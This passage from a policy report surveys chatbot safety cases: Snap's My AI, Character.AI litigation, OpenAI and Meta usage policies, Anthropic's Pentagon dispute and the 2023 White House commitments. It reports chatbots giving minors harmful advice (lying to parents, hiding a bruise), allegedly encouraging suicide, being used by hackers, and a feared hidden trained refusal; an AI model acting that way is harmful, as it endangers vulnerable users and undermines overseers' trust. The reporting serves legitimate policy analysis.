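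Other chatbots like Tessa also had measured benefits. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports a randomised trial of Topity, a body-image chatbot. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) ran an Australian trial of a chatbot that gives one session of support to people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* counts both, along with Tessa, as effective in controlled trials. It also reports high satisfaction among JEM's users, though in a survey with no control group.

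Tessa, JEM and the waiting-list chatbot all used scripts, so their results do not directly support generative chatbots. Better evidence came in March 2025, when a Dartmouth College team that included Nicholas Jacobson, one of Tessa's designers, reported a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot. The trial involved 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial supports developing such tools further, but not releasing one without that supervision.

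Faith Fischetti, a NEDA volunteer, suggested keeping both services, with a chatbot to sort requests at any hour and people to answer them. The chatbot could have done the sorting cheaply, and callers would have kept the human contact they valued. But running both would have cost more than the chatbot alone, and NEDA wanted to be rid of the helpline's liability.

### My AI on Snapchat

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, had a commercial reason to offer its chatbot, My AI. Platformer's *Can Snap snap back?* explained that users who ask for recommendations reveal what they might buy, which helps Snap sell advertising. Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023, then launched My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February and for everyone on 19 April.

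The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, investigated My AI. According to its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sent each question to OpenAI's model with the user's earlier questions, an indication of whether the user was aged 13 to 17, a rough location if the user had shared it, and Snap's instructions. Snap then checked the answer against a list of terms and replaced it with an error message if it found a match.

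Snap sometimes releases new features to subscribers first, to see how its keenest users respond. Many of the subscribers who used My AI before its general launch were children. In Britain, users aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in that period, compared with about 14.5% of Snapchat's.

Testers found serious faults in My AI during those weeks. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, told it that he was 15, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party. My AI also answered questions that an adult would have recognised as signs of abuse. When researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl asked about a trip with a 31-year-old man, it suggested how to lie to her parents. It later gave the same account advice on making her first sexual experience special. In another test, it explained how a child could hide a bruise from child protection officials.

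US senator Bennet (2023) described most of these tests in a letter to Snap and four other companies on 21 March. He asked them to say by 28 April whether they had assessed the risks to younger users before release. Snap released My AI to everyone on 19 April, before that deadline.

Snap had already said in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* that My AI would start consistently taking account of a user's stated birthdate. Parents would be able to see whether and how often a teenager used it, if the teenager had agreed to parental supervision. Snap also reported that 0.01% of My AI's responses were "non-conforming". Subscribers were sending My AI nearly two million messages a day, according to Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023), so even this rate would mean roughly 200 such responses daily.

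Snap's figure would also miss much of what the testers had found. Snap counted a response as non-conforming if its text referred to subjects such as violence, explicit sex or illegal drugs, and the most common examples were My AI repeating a user's inappropriate words. Advice on deceiving a parent could pass such a check because it can be worded politely.

### The British investigation

British data protection law requires an organisation to assess the risks before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the risk would still be high with safeguards in place, the organisation must consult the ICO before it starts. Snap completed its first assessment on 24 February 2023, three days before the subscriber launch.

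When the ICO informally asked to see the assessment that May, Snap declined but offered to answer general questions. The ICO then formally demanded the assessment and eventually received four versions. In all four, Snap had rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and recorded that it accepted the risk, but it had not consulted the ICO.

On 6 October the regulator announced a preliminary enforcement notice, which could have led to a ban on Snap offering My AI in Britain until it completed an adequate assessment. John Edwards, the commissioner, said the provisional findings suggested "a worrying failure" in the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had judged the risk to be medium but recorded it wrongly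 in the first assessment, then copied the error into the next three without noticing.

The ICO accepted the explanation, but remarked that Snap had repeated such an important error four times despite describing its process as rigorous. Snap submitted a fifth, much more detailed assessment on 22 November, and in May 2024 the ICO found that this version complied with the law. It closed the case without an enforcement notice or a fine. Stephen Almond, a senior ICO official, called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024).

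The investigation made Snap produce a better assessment than it had done voluntarily. But Snap didn't produce a compliant one until almost nine months after launching My AI, and it kept the product available throughout. A competitor would learn that it could launch first and complete the assessment when a regulator asked. Italy's regulator had acted faster against Replika that February, partly because the companion app had no real age check.

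Data protection law also covered only part of the problem. The ICO examined how Snap used children's information, not whether My AI gave children good advice. In August 2023, *Warner Presses AI Companies to Stop Promoting Eating Disorders*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, drew attention to tests in which My AI, ChatGPT and Bard all produced content promoting eating disorders. Common Sense Media's later review, *My AI*, found that unsafe answers to accounts posing as minors were still easy to reproduce.

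### The American referral

American child-privacy law was an even poorer fit. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the main federal statute requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. Snapchat's minimum age is 13, so the teenagers the testers posed as were too old for the statute to protect.

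The FTC was checking whether Snap had complied with a 2014 settlement over its earlier conduct when it widened the inquiry to include My AI. On 16 January 2025 it announced that it had sent the Justice Department a complaint about My AI's alleged harm to young users. The *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says there was reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to do so, but does not describe the evidence. The agency rarely publicises referrals, and it announced this one four days before a new president took office.

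Three commissioners voted for the announcement, with Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson absent. Ferguson (2025) called the meeting "farcical" in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Only a lawsuit or settlement could restrict Snap, so the referral itself did not. Utah sued Snap that June under state consumer law, partly over My AI. In September the FTC, now led by Ferguson, ordered seven companies, including Snap, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children.

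### Deaths, lawsuits and state laws

By then the worst allegations concerned Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued it too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

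Garcia's case tested whether product liability could apply to a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, and declined at that stage to hold that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. In January 2026 it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death.

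State legislatures moved faster than Congress. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. Injured users can sue under it for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law can be enforced even if no regulator notices the harm.

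These laws would have applied unevenly to the 2023 cases. My AI probably counts as a companion in California, since users could name it and give it a personality, and it remembered past conversations. But the state's rules focus on suicide and sexual content and would not clearly cover advice on hiding a bruise. Tessa and Koko fit the companion category less well, since Tessa delivered a short course and did not offer a relationship, and Koko's messages came from human volunteers. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, but its law exempts peer support and self-help material, so it probably does not cover services like Koko's.

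### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) linked the filing to the families' lawsuits.

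The lawsuits only partly explain the bankruptcy. The company told the court that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it unable to support the business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) put more weight on the cost of running the service. A company losing that much money might have failed even without the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability drives unsafe chatbots from the market.

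Bankruptcy limits how well liability works as a guardrail. A filing pauses most lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims have to share what is left with its other creditors. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in March 2023, but what its creditors can recover now depends largely on the proceeds of a court-supervised sale.

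## OpenAI's usage policies: rules for customers and their enforcement

Snap built My AI on OpenAI's model, and Koko's volunteers drafted their messages with GPT-3, so both organisations were subject to OpenAI's usage policy. For many businesses in 2023, a policy like this was the only rule specific to generative AI that they had agreed to follow. OpenAI wrote and interpreted its usage policy, and was supposed to enforce it against its own paying customers.

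### From a list to a closed account

A developer makes its list of prohibited uses binding by putting it in a contract, either the terms that a customer accepts when opening an account or the licence that comes with a downloadable model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a survey of 30 developers' policies, distinguishes these rules from a developer's decisions about how its model behaves. For example, the policy prohibits customers from asking for malware, while tuning makes the model likely to refuse if they ask anyway.

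When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can automatically check every request. Developers usually do this with a classifier, a program that scores text for categories such as violence or sexual content. If a score is high, the developer's system can block the answer or alert a human reviewer. The developer can then warn the customer, limit the number of requests or close the account.

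OpenAI used to learn of its customers' plans earlier because, until 9 November 2022, businesses had to register their applications with the company. It then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its *Usage Policies* (2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later. Monitoring shows the company what people type but not why, and a classifier that detects threats can't easily distinguish a persuasive letter written for a candidate from one written for a politics class.

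Deployers also take on duties to their own users. Under OpenAI's March 2023 policy, a chatbot had to disclose that it was an AI system, and consumer products in medicine, law and finance needed a disclaimer about the technology's limits. Klyman argues that usage policies often shift responsibility to people who are badly placed to carry it. A ban on self-harm content makes sense when a user wants to spread it online, but it does little for a person in crisis who asks a chatbot for help.

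### What OpenAI prohibited in March 2023

OpenAI merged its separate rules on content and applications in February 2023 and revised them again in March. Its *Usage policies* from that period allowed customers to build its models into websites, phone apps and workplace software, subject to these restrictions:

| Area | Examples of prohibited uses |
|---|---|
| Illegal or abusive material | Child sexual abuse material, hateful or violent content, malware |
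| Physical harm | Weapons development, "military and warfare", running power or water systems |
| Economic harm | Gambling, payday lending, automated decisions about credit or jobs |
| Deception | Scams, spam, disinformation, academic cheating |
| Sex and dating | Pornography, erotic chat, dating apps |
| Politics | Mass-produced or targeted campaign material, campaign chatbots |
| Privacy | Tracking people without their consent |
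| Professional advice | Tailored legal or financial advice with no qualified reviewer, medical diagnosis |
| Government decisions | Law enforcement, migration and asylum |

Many of these restrictions went further than the law, since dating apps, payday loans and campaign letters are legal in most of the United States. Many of the rules also concerned the customer's purpose, which is hard to detect by scanning text.

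### The campaign rule

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it barred political campaigns from using it. In March 2023 it narrowed the ban to the uses it considered riskiest, including producing material aimed at particular groups of voters, which could help someone spread tailored disinformation on a huge scale.

OpenAI enforced the new rule that spring against FiscalNote, a Washington company that had announced it would use ChatGPT in the lobbying industry. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that, after OpenAI intervened, FiscalNote cut the lines about lobbying from its announcement and added a note limiting the tool to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules.

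OpenAI also said in April that it was developing a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of election or lobbying text, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. In August, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump, which it wrote almost instantly. The newspaper concluded in *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023) that OpenAI had for months not enforced its ban.

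Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the Post that the company was still developing its safeguards and did not want to block legitimate material by mistake, such as a public health campaign or a small business's advertising. Avoiding such mistakes is difficult, and a single message does little harm. But the Post's prompt named both the candidate and the group of voters. A filter that caught only requests like that would have blocked very little legitimate work, although campaigners could soon have learned to rephrase their requests.

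The problem persisted after OpenAI restated the rule in January 2024. The Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes. McLaughlin (2024), NPR's cybersecurity correspondent, said that OpenAI could presumably stop someone from signing up with a campaign's email address, but that it was difficult to prove someone had used a chatbot, particularly in local races.

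That month OpenAI did ban Delphi, a start-up that had made a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The Post had already written about the bot. OpenAI seems to have enforced the campaign rule mainly against businesses that advertised their work, and a campaign worker with a private account faced little risk of enforcement. The ban on Delphi may only have moved the work elsewhere. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that the group planned to try again with an open-source model.

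### The military clause

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and removed the ban on "military and warfare" (Biddle, 2024, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*). OpenAI replaced the ban with a general instruction not to use the service to harm yourself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The new wording allowed far more military work, because much of that work, such as logistics, translation and writing software, involves no weapons.

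OpenAI's changelog said the revision made the policy clearer and gave more guidance for each service, but it did not mention the military. Niko Felix, a spokesman, said the company wanted a set of universal principles, according to Odessa Journal's *ChatGPT has been authorized for military use*. OpenAI also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the new policy, OpenAI told customers they should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", according to The Independent's *OpenAI*.

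OpenAI had a reasonable case for the change, since the old wording could have kept it from helping to defend an army hospital's network. But OpenAI could have written an exception for defensive work and announced it. Customers and staff who had relied on the ban learned from a journalist that it was gone.

OpenAI later worked with Anduril, a weapons company, on defence against drones, and in June 2025 won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Instead of the earlier public ban, its October 2025 policy requires customers to get case-by-case approval from OpenAI for national security and intelligence uses, and prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in that field without human review.

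### Llama 2: a licence without a monitor

Meta put the usage policy for Llama 2, its open-weight model of July 2023, in the licence. On paper, the policy was about as strict as OpenAI's, with 44 prohibited uses to OpenAI's 46 by Klyman's count. The prohibited uses included military use, weapons and the operation of heavy machinery. Meta did not ban political campaigning, so a group like the one behind the Phillips chatbot could have used Llama 2 without breaking a rule against campaigning.

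The licence also protected Meta's business. It barred customers from using Llama 2's output to train a competing model and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Users agreed to cover Meta's costs if a third party sued over their use of the model.

Llama 2's usage rules were much harder to enforce than ChatGPT's. Llama 2 runs on computers that users own or rent, so Meta never receives the prompts and answers and cannot scan them for violations. It also cannot cut users off, and they can remove the model's safeguards. Meta can sue if it learns of a breach some other way, but the licence relies on copyright, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

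In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorised and violated its policy, but it had no way to take the model back. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The policy's military clause then seemed to restrict which militaries could use Llama more than whether it could be used for warfare.

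The licence still had some value. Klyman expects most companies to comply with such terms because their lawyers dislike the risk, and most individuals have no wish to do anything prohibited. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 licence, which applied the same rules to many developers who might otherwise have had none.

There is also a strong case for accepting weaker control in exchange for openness. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a technology company. Researchers can study the model directly, and smaller firms can build on it without depending on a supplier that may raise its prices or withdraw the product. Klyman adds the political argument that open models let more people decide what counts as acceptable use, while closed developers decide for everyone. Open release therefore suits uses where a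 mistake is tolerable and the user deserves privacy, but is a poor choice for a capability that a single user could misuse to kill many people.

### Thirty policies, and few figures on enforcement

Klyman read 30 policies as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy had 69, the most of any, and one from the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute had six. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only 21 explicitly prohibited child abuse material. Klyman took this as a sign that some developers were more worried about their reputations than about harm or legal liability. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content in general, so those that didn't mention child abuse material still prohibited it.

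Only four of the policies explicitly covered content promoting eating disorders, and OpenAI's did not. Less than a year earlier, Senator Warner had complained about ChatGPT and My AI giving answers that promoted eating disorders.

The open-weight developers averaged 24.5 prohibitions and the closed ones 20. Klyman suggests several explanations, including that open developers often copy a standard licence and that a company loses little by adding a prohibition it cannot enforce.

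Much less was public about what happened to people who broke the rules. Of 14 developers that supplied information for a Stanford-led transparency project, 10 disclosed something about enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons for their enforcement decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. Social media companies, by comparison, regularly published enforcement reports.

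Stricter enforcement would have had drawbacks too. It requires developers to read more of what their customers write. It can also penalize the wrong people, such as charities that give drug users safety advice or researchers who break a model's rules to expose a fault. None of seven leading developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

Developers have since published more about enforcement. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that violated its policies since February 2024. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and broken into a few. It closed the accounts it found. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000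 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, a breach of its ban on training other models on Claude's output.

These reports are good evidence that developers monitor their services and close accounts, but much weaker evidence of how well the monitoring works, because the developer chooses which cases to publish and can only describe those it caught. The hackers in the November case had already broken into some of their targets when they were detected. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, which fills part of the gap Klyman found. But the number of bans doesn't show how many violators remain, and outsiders can't verify the count with a single prompt, as the Post did when it tested the campaign rule. The Post tested an ordinary political message, whereas the misuse reports mostly concern spies, criminals and rivals, so a developer may be diligent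 about those and still not enforce its campaign rule.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In all these cases the developer had more power than the customer, or could at least do without its business. In 2026 Anthropic tried to make the US Defense Department follow two limits in Anthropic's usage policy.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its policy for this work to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and could not see the department's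 prompts. Meta likewise could not enforce its rules technically or see the prompts when people ran Llama 2 on their own computers.

| Model | Can the developer see prompts? | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Warn the user, limit use or close the account |
| Llama 2 | No | Sue, if it learns of the breach |
| Claude, on military systems | No | Rely on the contract, if it learns of the breach |

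In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the last two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep sabotaged equipment out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

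Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

The department argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters, and that existing law already limits them. Emil Michael, an official, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military call them for permission to exceed a limit, even during an operation. According to Lawfare, the government also feared undisclosed guardrails that reflected the company's private morality. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal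 Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or restrict vital technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

Anthropic replied that it was describing its product's limits and not directing operations. Its tests suggested that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets on its own. It also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had never anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

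Anthropic's position on weapons is the stronger of the two, since a manufacturer knows more than its customers about how its product fails. Its position on surveillance depends more on a view of what the law should be, and the government could fairly object to a company settling that question by contract. But the government had signed contracts containing both limits and granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force. If it no longer liked the terms, it could buy from someone else, which is a much smaller step than telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

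### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. Once installed, Claude does not change and Anthropic cannot access it, and the military tests each version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here". But Lin also held that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

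A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had stressed that such models are unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

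Katsas's concern has some basis, since Anthropic could train a hidden refusal into its next model and testers might miss it. But any other developer could do the same, and Anthropic had at least stated its limits openly. If a supplier is judged untrustworthy for stating its limits, other developers have a reason to keep quiet about theirs. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic made a related argument in October when it asked the full appeals court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

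The administration was divided. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Meanwhile, other parts of the government had been discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, for cybersecurity.

The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. A win for Anthropic could lift the supply chain label, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's limits. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026)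 reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that by early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned, and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

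## The White House commitments of July 2023 and what companies did about them

On 21 July 2023 seven AI developers made eight public promises at the White House about safety, security and public trust. President Biden's officials had asked the companies to accept more limits and negotiated the list with them, but gave nobody the job of checking whether they kept to it. Three years later, in its dispute with Anthropic, the US government under a different administration wanted the company to drop limits it had set for itself.

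### Eight promises and sixteen companies

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Commitment | What a company promised |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, with outside experts, for risks such as biological weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards and news of emerging dangers |
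| 3. Model-weight security | Protect the parameters, or "weights", of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff |
| 4. Outside reports | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find faults |
| 5. Watermarking | Develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety test results of major new models |
| 7. Research on social risks | Work on bias, privacy and safety, and protect children |
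| 8. Public benefit | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help educate the public |

Some of these promises are much more specific than others. Under the third, a company must allow only employees whose jobs require it to access the weights, and must set up a programme to detect insider threats. Under the seventh, companies only "commit generally" to aims such as advancing privacy and protecting children. The eighth is largely a promise to develop useful AI, which the companies already wanted to do.

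Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024. Neither Snap, which had offered a chatbot to teenagers, nor Cass, which had offered one to patients, signed.

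### Which models the promises covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Every model on the market was therefore exempt, including those behind ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and Llama 2, which Meta had released three days earlier.

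The clause is also ambiguous about what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover any model more powerful than GPT-4, which by 2026 includes many. If the frontier moves as companies release better models, the commitments cover only a model more powerful than all the others, and they never require a company that stays slightly behind the leader to red-team its models. The text also doesn't explain how to compare two models "overall" when one might be better at writing code and the other at chemistry.

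For the September round, the White House changed the testing clause to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This was an improvement because several of the new signatories were well behind OpenAI and might otherwise have promised very little. But the clause still didn't apply if a company built a risky product on one of its older or smaller models.

### What the commitments left out

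The commitments do not address how companies choose their training data. The text uses the word "training" once, about educating students and workers, and "data" once, about watermarks. Its two references to intellectual property are both to the companies' own. Under Commitment 6, companies agree to report a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests, but they can do so without naming any dataset. Meta's refusal to disclose Llama 2's training data would therefore have broken none of the eight commitments, even if the model had been in scope.

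Stability AI signed the White House commitments in September 2023, three months before Stanford researchers reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a source of the company's training data. Its promise to protect children did not specifically require it to check that data, but its later promise to Thorn did.

The commitments also leave a company free to release a model whatever its tests find, though it has to look for dangerous abilities and report on them. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* called the lack of detail on how companies decide to deploy a model, or to make it open-weight, one of the most notable omissions. Some companies later addressed release decisions in their own scaling policies. Tech Policy Press' *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* objected that red-teaming is less effective if independent experts do not validate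 it. The commitments do call for outside experts to take part in the tests, but the company picks them.

The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement.

One possible route to a penalty was through the FTC, which can treat a broken public promise as deception. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, wrote that the FTC had been "charged with enforcing the commitments", but the commitments do not mention the agency. A company that promised bounties and never offered any might have been vulnerable. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to "commit generally" to protecting children. None of the cases in the FTC's Operation AI Comply concerned these promises.

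### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the commitments with what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. They divided each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no questions based on its own wording, for a total of 30 indicators.

The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, product policies and similar documents. They also used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find pages they might have missed, and read those pages themselves. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so each company could raise its score by publishing more.

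Commitment 3, on model-weight security, includes "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", and one of its three indicators covers this. To assess Meta on that indicator, the researchers searched the company's documents, then asked Perplexity what Meta had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit, and checked the links. They did not find enough evidence, so Meta scored 0. It also scored 0 on the other two indicators, which concern cybersecurity for the weights and limits on staff access, giving it 0 out of 3 for the commitment. One adequate document about an insider-threat programme would have raised that score to 33%.

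Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on model-weight security, and the average score was 17%, the lowest for any commitment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8 of the points awarded, out of a possible 48 (three indicators for each company). The commitment is important because a developer has as little control over stolen weights as over weights it has released openly.

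The average score across all eight commitments was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest, at 13% (4 of the 30), although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. On six of the commitments, at least one company got full marks, so most of the promises were possible to keep and document.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. The other ten companies must therefore have averaged about 45% or less. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum after signing the commitments, according to *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*. This is one of the clearer cases of companies doing what they had just promised. The comparison between members and other companies is slightly circular, because four of the 30 indicators, those on information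 sharing, give companies credit for having such a forum. Those four cannot explain the whole gap, however. The Forum's members also had more staff to write reports, and most had signed a year or more before Apple.

### What a score of zero means

A company that kept a promise privately scored the same as one that broke it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that only commitment 6 required companies to publish anything. The problem is probably worst for model-weight security, since publishing details of how a company protects its most valuable files could help thieves. The 17% is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of poor security. Still, a company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it, and Wang and colleagues think most companies could disclose more without harming their interests.

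The method can also score companies too generously. Companies earn points for documents they wrote themselves, and the researchers could not inspect what the companies did internally. For example, one indicator is whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. A company could earn that point with a well-written web page even if its managers overruled the team in private, as Google's reportedly did before the launch of Bard.

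A high score also does not show that the commitments changed what a company did. OpenAI and Microsoft had red-teamed GPT-4 months before they signed. Some other signatories scored badly on promises that hardly applied to them, such as securing model weights when they mostly used other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommend more specific promises, written for each type of company, and a public report after six months on what each company did about each promise. Such a report would have been easy to require in 2023 and would have made most of their search for evidence unnecessary.

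A clearer failure came after the study's cutoff, in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results and limits. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites this as a breach of the promise on public reporting. Google had called the release experimental, and it published a short card about three weeks later. But many people could use the model by then, and the commitment applied to "all new significant model public releases within scope", with no exception for experimental releases.

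### An order with a duty to report

The government's next step, Executive Order 14110, was compulsory. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. By most estimates that was about five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so the order, like the July commitments, was aimed at future models. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

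The company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the training process and the weights, who owned the weights, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful. The threshold for a cluster was $10^{20}$ operations a second, and at that speed a training run reaches the reporting threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 12\ \text{days}$$

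In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at full speed.

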